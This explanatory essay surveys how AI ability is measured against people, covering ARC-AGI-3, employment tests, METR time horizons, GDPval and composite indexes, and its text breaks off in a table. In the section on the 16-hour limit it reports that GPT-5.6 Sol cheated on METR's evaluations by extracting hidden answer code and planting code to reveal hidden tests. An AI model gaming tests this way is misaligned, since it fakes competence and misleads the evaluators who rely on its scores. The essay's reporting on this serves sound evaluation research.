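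Training aimed at the format is a more serious problem for Chollet, because his argument depends on companies being unable to get a good score by training on similar puzzles. The foundation itself says such training may account for some of their success on the first two versions. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. Cognizant's model, trained from scratch only on ARC data, solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles with 75 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of what a leading language model has.

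The foundation's remedy for ARC-AGI-3, making the private games unlike the public ones, may have only partly worked. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. It compares the model's record score with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, and it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning says this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the improvement to better reasoning, and both explanations could be partly right.

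Even without such training, ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of what Chollet's definition requires. It counts the experience a system gains during the game, but not the experience it had beforehand. The human players also had a lifetime of experience, and some had no doubt played many video games. Nobody knows how to measure a lifetime and a training run on the same scale, so the test can't equalize prior experience and can only use games that should be new to both people and machines.

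Astra also cost roughly twenty times as much per game as a successful person. Its best run came to about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, while the human players earned about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost because the foundation considers efficiency part of intelligence, but the score itself ignores cost, and a system could think for a week before each move without losing a point. Chollet's formula also leaves out computing power, so the expense doesn't lower Astra's intelligence as he defines it, though it does count against any claim that Astra learned as cheaply as a person.

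ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and says that by its measure of action efficiency the model "matched and surpassed human parity". It does not claim that Astra is AGI, and says it made clear at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove that a model is AGI. It defines an AGI as a system that could acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently, and no finite set of games could establish that. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, because a machine that can't learn something people can is not yet an AGI, while a machine that passes may still fail on the next version.

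The foundation designs each version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), so there will be a next one. Designing tests this way comes close to the CAPTCHA problem that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo warned about. Chollet's definition offers some protection because it requires new tasks to test learning, not just defeat machines. But ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says the foundation plans to launch in early 2027, is meant to test the invention of new ideas. Untrained members of the public may not find that easy in a 90-minute session, so the foundation may need a different group of people for its baseline.

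## Doing the work that people are paid for

Chollet accepts skill as the right measure when people only want a task done. Employers often want only that, and several proposed tests measure whether a machine can do the work that people do for a living.

Paid work already has standards that AI researchers didn't have to invent. Law partners know what an acceptable brief looks like, and restaurant managers can recognise a clean plate. The results also matter to people who have never heard of AI benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3. In *Beyond the Turing Test*, the blogger amistrongeryet thinks the key question about AI is no longer "can it think" but "can it hold down a job". A machine can't do a bookkeeper's job just by seeming human, because someone will check whether the accounts balance.

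### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed the employment test in a 2005 article. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Nilsson proposed measuring progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. A job would count if machines could do it, even if employers kept hiring people for it.

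Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs. His lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), list 22 of them, including financial examiner, computer programmer, roofer's helper, dishwasher and marriage counsellor. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his answer to colleagues who might call the test far too difficult: "After all, humans do all of those things."

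No single human does all the jobs on Nilsson's list, which describes a whole workforce. A machine could match any one of those workers long before it matched them all, so Nilsson's test sets a much higher standard than a comparison with an individual.

The fraction would also change if the tester counted workers or wages instead of job titles. "Geographer" and "retail salesperson" each take up one line of the list, but the United States has only a couple of thousand geographers and millions of retail salespeople.

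A more basic problem is that single-purpose machines can raise the fraction. Dishwashing machines have taken over much of one job in the sample, though nobody thinks they are intelligent. Enough such machines could in principle cover the whole list, much as a bundle of special algorithms could pass an IQ test. Nilsson wanted researchers to build general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of the jobs, but a tester who only counts jobs can't tell one such system from many specialised ones.

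### Smaller tests of the same kind

Nobody has tested a single system on Nilsson's full list, which would be an enormous undertaking. Later proposals are smaller, and some test everyday or academic tasks instead of paid work.

| Proposal | Pass condition | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee test, from a 2007 remark by Steve Wozniak | A robot walks into an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee | No formal trial is known |
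| Robot college student, Ben Goertzel, 2012 | A robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and gets its degree | No robot is known to have earned a degree this way |
| Modern Turing test, Mustafa Suleyman, 2023 | An AI turns $100,000 into $1 million in a few months by selling things online | No full trial is known |
| Ten tasks, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, 2024 | AI can do at least eight of the ten | The bet they made on it runs to the end of 2027 |
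| Turing-AGI test, Andrew Ng, 2026 | A computer does several days of work set by a judge as well as a skilled person would | Ng proposed a competition, and no result is known |

According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), Apple co-founder Wozniak predicted that nobody would ever build a robot that could make coffee in an unfamiliar house. He did not intend this as a test. The robot would have to find the kitchen, the coffee and a cup, then work out how to use the coffee machine. Foresight Institute points out that the cleaner's job in Nilsson's sample includes all this and more. An older post, Foresight Institute's *AI*, doubted that any robot of its day could come close. Robots have improved since then, but even a pass would now be hard to interpret. Chollet's objection to measuring skill would apply, since a company could train a robot in thousands of kitchens.

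Training for Goertzel's test would be harder, because a degree takes years and covers many subjects. Universities already have examiners who decide who passes. The robot would have to remember in its third year what it learned in its first, and both models that Hendrycks and colleagues scored got zero for storing long-term memories.

Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wanted to test whether an AI could pursue an open-ended goal in the real world. It would have to research a market, design a product, find a manufacturer and sell the result, with people approving a few steps such as opening a bank account. Money makes the score objective, but profit depends on more than ability. The AI might pick a product just before it became fashionable, or face a competitor willing to sell at a loss. If many copies of the same AI took the test at once, they would compete with one another and most would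 fail, despite being equally able. A gambler making fair bets has a one in ten chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million before going broke, by luck alone. Suleyman's rules exclude casinos, but one success in business would still be weak evidence of ability. Most competent adults would also fail the test.

Marcus and Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, chose their ten tasks for a bet. Some are ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film. Others are feats very few people manage, such as writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay or making a Nobel-worthy discovery. The AGI Society reports that the two men would treat success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. Almost nobody could do eight of them, so a machine that fell short might still be as capable as a typical person. Several of the tasks also need a judge's opinion, for example on whether a screenplay deserves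 an Oscar.

*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes the test closest to ordinary employment. The candidate gets a computer with a web browser and software such as Zoom, but doesn't know in advance what the job will be. A judge might train it as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and give it feedback as it works. Ng chose this format because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any set of questions published in advance. As in Turing's test, the judge is free to choose the questions, which makes the test hard to prepare for, but the candidate doesn't have to deceive anyone.

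But Ng's proposal doesn't specify how many jobs a system must do, how many judges must examine it, or how they should decide whether two call-centre operators are equally good. A judge who chose data entry and one who chose crisis counselling could reach opposite verdicts on the same machine. Ng hoped that a competition that every system failed would reduce the hype about AGI.

### Measuring work in hours

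METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate. The length of a task is the time it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. This means o3 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 110 minutes, though the model usually finishes much faster.

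METR first measures how long its tasks take people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and work as quickly as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a very slow result than an ordinary average would. If one person took one hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

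Next, the model attempts each task six times. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, and METR rescores them where necessary. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>b</sup>)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction inside the brackets is 1 and *P* is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the same curve reaches 0.8.

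A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. When METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, or two working days. Estimates of its 80% horizon range from about three hours to four, the figure the writer Ramez Naam gives in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. An employer who can easily check the work and discard failures might go by the 50% horizon, but one who needs the work to be right four times out of five could trust the model only with tasks that take a person three or four hours.

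Many jobs require a success rate above 80%. Suppose Mythos Preview's 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours and its 80% horizon exactly three hours. The curve would then predict success on 64% of eight-hour tasks and 91% of one-hour tasks, but it would predict 99% success only on tasks under four minutes long. The four-minute figure is only an illustration, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them accurately would take many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

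A model with a 50% success rate can also succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so an employer could not fix those failures by asking it to try again.

Equal ratios of human time also do not represent equal increases in difficulty for machines. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon could double at a steady rate even if the speed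 at which models were improving changed greatly.

### Why 16 hours was the limit

In May 2026 METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The tasks in its original suite took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). A later suite had more long tasks, but when a model succeeds on most of them, there are few results near the task length at which it would succeed half the time. Small changes in the fitted curve can then move that length, called the model's time horizon, by many hours.

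There was also little data on how long the long tasks take people. When METR (2026) announced the later suite in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that it classed as taking eight hours or more. It estimated the rest because few professionals will spend two days on a task whose answer someone already knows, and those who will are expensive.

Cheating made the best models even harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In others, it planted code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests. Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts. A test of work is harder to pass by imitation, but automatic scoring gives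 models new ways to fake competence. Programmers once gave Loebner Prize entrants fake typing errors to impress the judges, whereas Sol found its own ways to look more competent than it was.

On 20 November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of their post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

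The same update found that models were weaker at work that requires judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had improved at designing evaluations, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar", but this kind of work is much harder to measure in hours.

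### Direct comparisons with professionals

METR's tasks come mainly from computing. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the economy by comparing models with professionals in 44 occupations. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. People with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. An expert needs an average of seven hours to complete a task.

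For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked the expert's work against the models' without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

This score is further from parity than it looks, because ties count in the model's favour, which puts parity above 50%. If two equally good experts tied a fifth of the time, each would win or tie 60% of the comparisons. The graders also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and could sometimes have guessed which work came from a machine, since Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude did especially well on document formatting and slide layout, so the score partly reflects appearance, which matters in many jobs but may impress graders more than it helps clients.

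Models have improved since then. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons. OpenAI has since built an internal successor to the test, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on this newer test. The gain alone doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

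Freelance projects gave a very different result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects include product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. They took people 28.9 hours on average, although half took less than 11.5 hours. An AI agent received the original brief and files, and trained evaluators compared its work with the freelancer's. A project counted as automated only if the AI's work was at least as good and a reasonable client would have accepted it.

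The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, within weeks of GDPval's 47.6%. The 2.5% figure is too old to show how much freelance work models can do now. The freelance projects were about four times as long on average as GDPval's tasks, and many called for three-dimensional models, video or audio, which the models of the time handled badly. Mazeika and colleagues regarded GDPval's tasks as kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. A model could be good at those parts of a job and still be unable to deliver a whole project. Either score alone would have given a badly mistaken idea in late 2025 of how close machines were to replacing professionals.

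### What a clean task leaves out

Even a whole freelance project is better defined than most jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues put everything the model needed into the request, whereas much of a real job is finding out what needs doing. The models they tested did worse when given less context. The researchers also excluded work that depends on talking to other people, unwritten knowledge, or an employer's own software. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that required dealing with people.

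METR gives similar reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. Its professionals come to each task with as little background knowledge as a new employee or contractor, so someone who has worked on the project for years might need far less than two hours for a two-hour task. AI agents also did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when testers judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

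Figures from OpenAI suggest that agents can manage much longer tasks on a test suite than in a company's own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The task length at which agents succeeded half the time was therefore probably no more than a few hours on this work, whereas reports at the time put it at about a working week on METR's new suite.

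Naam thinks such figures show that the well-known charts are wrong about real work. He calculates that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap comes from how people estimate task length, because he says a specialist may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR used. But a tenfold difference would not fully explain a 33-fold gap. The gap seems real, but its size is uncertain, partly because his comparison relies on his own adjustment of OpenAI's data and on projected horizons that METR had not measured.

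Most of these tests leave out robotics. About half of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample require physical presence, including home health aide, engine repairer and security guard. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index exclude physical work, and Ng's candidate works only at a computer. This omission is defensible in a test of intelligence, because requiring a body would bring back the problem with Harnad's Total Turing Test. But passing such a test would show only that a machine can do remote work, so its makers could not claim that it had passed Nilsson's test.

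Another objection, from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, is that new technology often changes a whole process instead of taking over what a person did. A bank that lets customers pay by phone needs fewer tellers, but no machine has learned to be a teller. The number of jobs that disappear is therefore a poor measure of how many jobs machines can do. It can also understate that number, because licensing laws, liability and customers' preferences may keep people in jobs that a machine could do well. Patwardhan and colleagues chose to test models directly because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy.

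## Whether one scale can rank both machines and people

An employer choosing between a bookkeeper and a program only has to compare them at bookkeeping. But judging whether a machine is as intelligent as a person, or forecasting when one will be, requires combining results from many kinds of task. Researchers disagree about whether the combined ranking means much.

People who want a single score mostly want it to compare systems over time. Benchmarks saturate, meaning that top scores get too high to separate systems, and new models often skip the tests that older ones took. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that a composite score can compare models that never took the same test and track trends for longer. A forecast of human-level AI by 2030 also assumes a single threshold, but if there are several, machines may reach them at different dates.

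Some opponents reply that intelligence consists of several abilities, and that strength in one may not make up for weakness in another. Others think the right measure depends on what the tester wants to know.

### How the choice of average picks the winner

Suppose two systems take three tests, each marked out of 100.

| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
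| X | 95 | 95 | 30 | **73.3** | 64.7 |
| Y | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | **70** |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by three. Anyone who uses it assumes that a point gained on one test makes up for a point lost on any other, so X's two leads of 25 points outweigh its deficit of 40. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the cube root, so doubling one score makes up for halving another, and a zero on any test makes the whole result zero. In the ability profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scores zero for storing long-term memories, so a geometric mean would cut its total from 57% to zero.

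The arithmetic mean suits a system whose user can cover for its weakness. The geometric mean better suits a pilot, since superb navigation does not make up for being unable to land. Here the two means rank X and Y differently only if X's third score is between 20 and about 38. Below that range Y ranks higher under both, and above it X does.

Rescaling the scores can also change the order, even before anyone chooses a rule for combining them. If the third test is multiple choice with four options, guessing earns 25%. Rescaling so that guessing earns zero turns X's 30 into 6.7 and Y's 70 into 60. Y then leads on the arithmetic mean too, by 66.7 to 65.6.

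When one system does better than another on every test, both averages put it ahead. The averages can disagree when each system does better on some tests, as has happened in most comparisons between people and machines so far.

### Wang's five kinds of AI

The computer scientist Pei Wang thinks the disagreement starts with what people mean by artificial intelligence. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Wang distinguishes five conceptions, each with its own standard.

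| Conception | What the builder is trying to achieve | A matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | A machine that resembles the human brain | Comparing the model with a brain |
| Behaviour | A machine that acts like a person | Turing's game or a human IQ test |
| Capability | A machine that solves hard problems | A Go match or a benchmark |
| Function | A machine with a list of cognitive functions | Checking the functions one by one |
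| Principle | A machine that follows a general rule of rationality | Legg and Hutter's universal measure |

Wang thinks the question of whether a team simulating neurons or a team building a Go champion has the more intelligent machine has no answer, because the teams have different aims. A buyer could still give both machines the same work and see which does it better. Wang accepts such comparisons but says they are about skill, not intelligence. He would compare a machine with a person by how fast each one's score rises with experience, much as Chollet would.

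Wang also distinguishes comparing from measuring. A tester may be able to rank some pairs of systems but not others, because in those other pairs each system does better in a different environment. Mathematicians call such a ranking a *partial order*, and no single number can represent it fully. If a number is needed, Wang suggests the percentage of comparable systems that a system outranks, which would change whenever the group of systems did.

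He adds that giving human problems to a robot with quite different sensors would be pointless. To get round this, *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) proposes a universal test that keeps the task the same but adapts the *interface*, the way the test taker receives the problem and responds. The paper mentions Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. Doctors assumed she was in a vegetative state until someone realised she could spell out words by blinking. A fair interface must not reveal part of the solution or hide information that the task provides. Adapting the interface deals with differences in bodies and senses, but testers would still have to agree on the tasks.

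### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

A scale marked in human units would be easier to defend if human intelligence were general. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a winner of computing's Turing Award who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that people only think of themselves as general and that "it's simply an illusion". His example was chess, which people play worse than machines because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

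Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he regards the brain as an approximate Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, which could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

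LeCun and three co-authors answered him two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people have neither kind of intelligence, because limited memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A simple count shows how tiny that fraction is. Twenty yes-or-no facts can describe about a million different cases, and there are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> possible rules for sorting those cases into two groups. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so a person could learn one only by memorising a million answers. The count supports LeCun's point but also makes it less damaging, since few people would call someone unintelligent for failing to memorise a random list.

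Neither side's idea of generality gives a scale for ranking machines against people. Hassabis's definition does not separate a person from an ordinary laptop, which is also an approximate Turing machine. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure how quickly a system adapts to important new tasks, but somebody has to decide which tasks are important. They do show that "human level" describes one species' particular mix of strengths. A machine could be far above that level in some ways and below it in others, and this would not place it partway along a single scale.

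### The general factor in people and in language models

The case for a single score is strongest for people, because of the general factor *g*, proposed by the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904. The average correlation between people's scores on different tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that *g* accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's test performance. The rest comes from narrower abilities and measurement error, so even for people a single score leaves out a lot.

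Psychologists also disagree about what the factor is. It may be a single capacity, such as how fast the brain works, or only a summary of many overlapping mental processes, as a stock-market index summarises share prices without setting them. Krakauer (2026) applies the same distinction to machines in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

Language models' test scores fit a single factor even better than people's do. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models, mostly small ones, on 12 tests. The average correlation was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found 90%, though for only 19 models on five benchmarks.

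Part of this agreement comes from comparing models of different ages. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2023 at almost everything, which raises every correlation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns of this too. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, his figure fell from 90% to 77%. The tests in Ilić and Gignac's study also had a median of 300 questions, far more than a person could answer without tiring, and longer tests give steadier scores. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, which full human test batteries include. The common factor among models is probably real, but these figures exaggerate how much stronger it is than the human one.

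Researchers have also found hints of further factors. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variation, but up to three pass a check against random data. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a borderline second factor, which seems to combine skill at long computer tasks with weakness at vision and mathematics. The *ADELE technical blog* cites an earlier analysis that found three factors where Ilić found one, and attributes such conflicts partly to tests that cover too few abilities.

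Krakauer thinks models are becoming more specialised. His common factor explained 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven from the following six months. With so few models, the drop may be chance. He also reports that most of the correlations left after removing the common factor were negative, averaging −0.24, and he interprets this as a trade-off between abilities. But removing the factor produces negative correlations by itself. When five tests count almost equally towards the factor, each model's five remainders add up to about zero, so if one is high, the others must be lower on average. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation must be about −0.25, whether or not the models' abilities trade off.

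### How Epoch combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, turns scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some DeepMind researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch runs the index independently. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams.

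Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. The third model's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, which puts all three models on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer estimates all three together by finding values that fit the published scores.

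Two equally difficult benchmarks can have different slopes, meaning that scores rise faster with ability on one than on the other. ARC-AGI-1 and a programming test called WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ECI of 140 should score about 25% on ARC-AGI-1 and 39% on WeirdML, while one with an ECI of 150 should score 72% and 59%. ARC-AGI-1 is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty, but worse at separating models far above or below it.

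Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets water's freezing point at 0 and its boiling point at 100. As with IQ, the ratio between two scores has no meaning.

The formula assumes that each model has a single level of capability, as a chess player has one Elo rating. Evidence for this comes from how similarly models rank on most tests. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and still 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. When a model has an uneven profile, the index treats its unexpectedly high and low scores as noise. This works well for tracking the field, but it would hide the weakness that an employer of system X most needs to know about.

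### Why the models' factor may not be the human one

The ECI ranks models against one another and includes no people. Adding human scores to its data would not be enough to rank people on the same scale, because a common factor describes only how the members of one group differ from one another.

Three people might score 80, 85 and 90 on visual puzzles and 20, 30 and 40 on a science exam, while three models score 20, 30 and 40 on the puzzles and 80, 85 and 90 on the exam. Within each group, a higher score on one test goes with a higher score on the other, so one number can rank the group on both tests. Across all six, those who do well on the puzzles do badly on the exam, so no single number can rank them all correctly on both tests.

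The factor also has different causes in the two groups. Krakauer points out that developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, train most models on overlapping internet text, and tune them for well-known benchmarks. Any of these practices could make models' scores rise together, whereas people are not designed to outscore earlier generations on the same tests.

An ability that no model has does not affect the general factor, because the factor is calculated from differences between models. If every model in a sample scores zero for remembering what it learned last week, the analysis would still find a strong general factor, but that factor would not reflect a weakness that sets all the models apart from people.

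In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab put people on an index like Epoch's. It found that most people do almost perfectly on puzzles like ARC-AGI and near chance on a graduate-level science exam, while many models do the opposite. To fit everyone on one scale, the researchers had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy. An index with four abilities instead of one was far better at predicting scores held back from the calculation.

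At the end of August 2026, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. They were about level with skilled generalists at long computer tasks. In abstract reasoning, they were probably above the average person but below experts. The date when models match people therefore varies with the skill and the people chosen. It has already passed for scientific knowledge, but if the trends continue, models won't match the best human reasoners until 2028.

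These results are tentative. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test takers and benchmarks, and they had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person in reasoning. Models have since improved on ARC-AGI-2, one of the benchmarks that define that ability, so the gap may have narrowed.

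### Between one number and many

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a compromise in *Levels of AGI*, which rates performance and generality separately. It has five performance levels, from emerging to superhuman. The middle three are competent, expert and virtuoso, which require a system to match at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, respectively. The paper also classes each system as narrow or general. A chess program can be superhuman but narrow, while Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as general but emerging.

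This keeps a brilliant specialist from outranking a broadly useful system, but it still has to combine different abilities into one level. A general system has to reach a level on most cognitive tasks, and the word "most" acts as an averaging rule. If the scores of X and Y were percentiles among skilled adults, X would be an expert on two of the three tests and Y would be competent on all three. X would rank higher, despite scoring 30 on the third test. The profile that Burnell and colleagues later proposed avoids this problem by giving no overall level.

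In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rate the questions before they rate the test takers. A language model applies written guidelines to judge how much each question demands on 18 scales, such as reasoning or knowledge of a particular field. A legal question might demand a lot of specialist knowledge but little reasoning. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

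Unlike a ranking within a group, a scale of this kind does not shift when better models arrive. It can also explain why a system fails one question and passes another on the same benchmark. But it depends on accurate ratings, and it produces 18 numbers with no rule for deciding whether one system is ahead of another.

### What evidence would favour either side

A better test of the single scale would give several hundred people and several hundred models the same wide range of tasks, including some that models have not trained for and some that require vision or remembering information for weeks. Researchers could calculate one score for each test taker from half of the tasks and use it to predict results on the other half. A single scale would be justified if the predictions were equally good for people and machines, and if the ranking stayed much the same when the task scores were averaged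 in different ways.

The case against a single scale would be stronger if people and models with equal total scores kept differing in the same ways, for instance if the models always scored higher on knowledge and lower on memory. If a second factor kept appearing in large samples of models released at about the same time, that would also be evidence against a single scale, even for machines alone.

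Wang disagrees about what to measure, so no pattern of scores would settle his objection. But the two sides would not need to agree on a single scale if a machine did at least as well as a given group of people on every ability either side cared about. Any sensible way of combining the results would then rank the machine at or above that group.

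## Whether a score means the same for a machine as for a person

Equal scores show that a machine matches a group of people on an ability only if the scores mean the same thing, which is doubtful even on a single test. The result depends on which people took the test and under what conditions. The machine may also have practised on the questions, or given a right answer that it would not repeat.

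### Which people set the human level

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, has two very different human scores. Workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website got 34.5% right, when guessing would earn 25%. The researchers estimated that experts would get 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real exam candidates where they had data and an educated guess elsewhere. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, above the Mechanical Turk workers and far below the estimate for experts.

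A good education in another subject may not help much on specialist questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from 2023, people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, despite spending over half an hour on each question with free use of the web. GPT-4 got 39%, well below the specialists. Excluding clear mistakes that the specialists recognised afterwards raises their score to 74%, so whether a machine scoring 70% has overtaken them depends on whether those mistakes count.

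By 2025 the leading models had saturated MMLU, scoring over 90%. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI responded with *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of expert-level questions in dozens of subjects. According to the University of Sydney (2026), nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and the organisers rejected any question that a leading model could answer. The first models to take the exam were therefore bound to do badly. The organisers applied no such filter for people, so early gaps between machine and human scores partly reflect how the questions were selected.

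Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam — which its creators say is the toughest* reports that Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025, scored 48.4%, and that experts score about 90% in their own domains. No known published trial has tested experts on the exam. Even if the 90% is accurate, it describes a panel of specialists rather than one person. The table compares that figure with rough estimates for individuals.

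| Who takes the exam | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| An adult who guesses on the multiple-choice questions | 5% |
| A specialist whose field supplies 2% of the questions | 6.5% |
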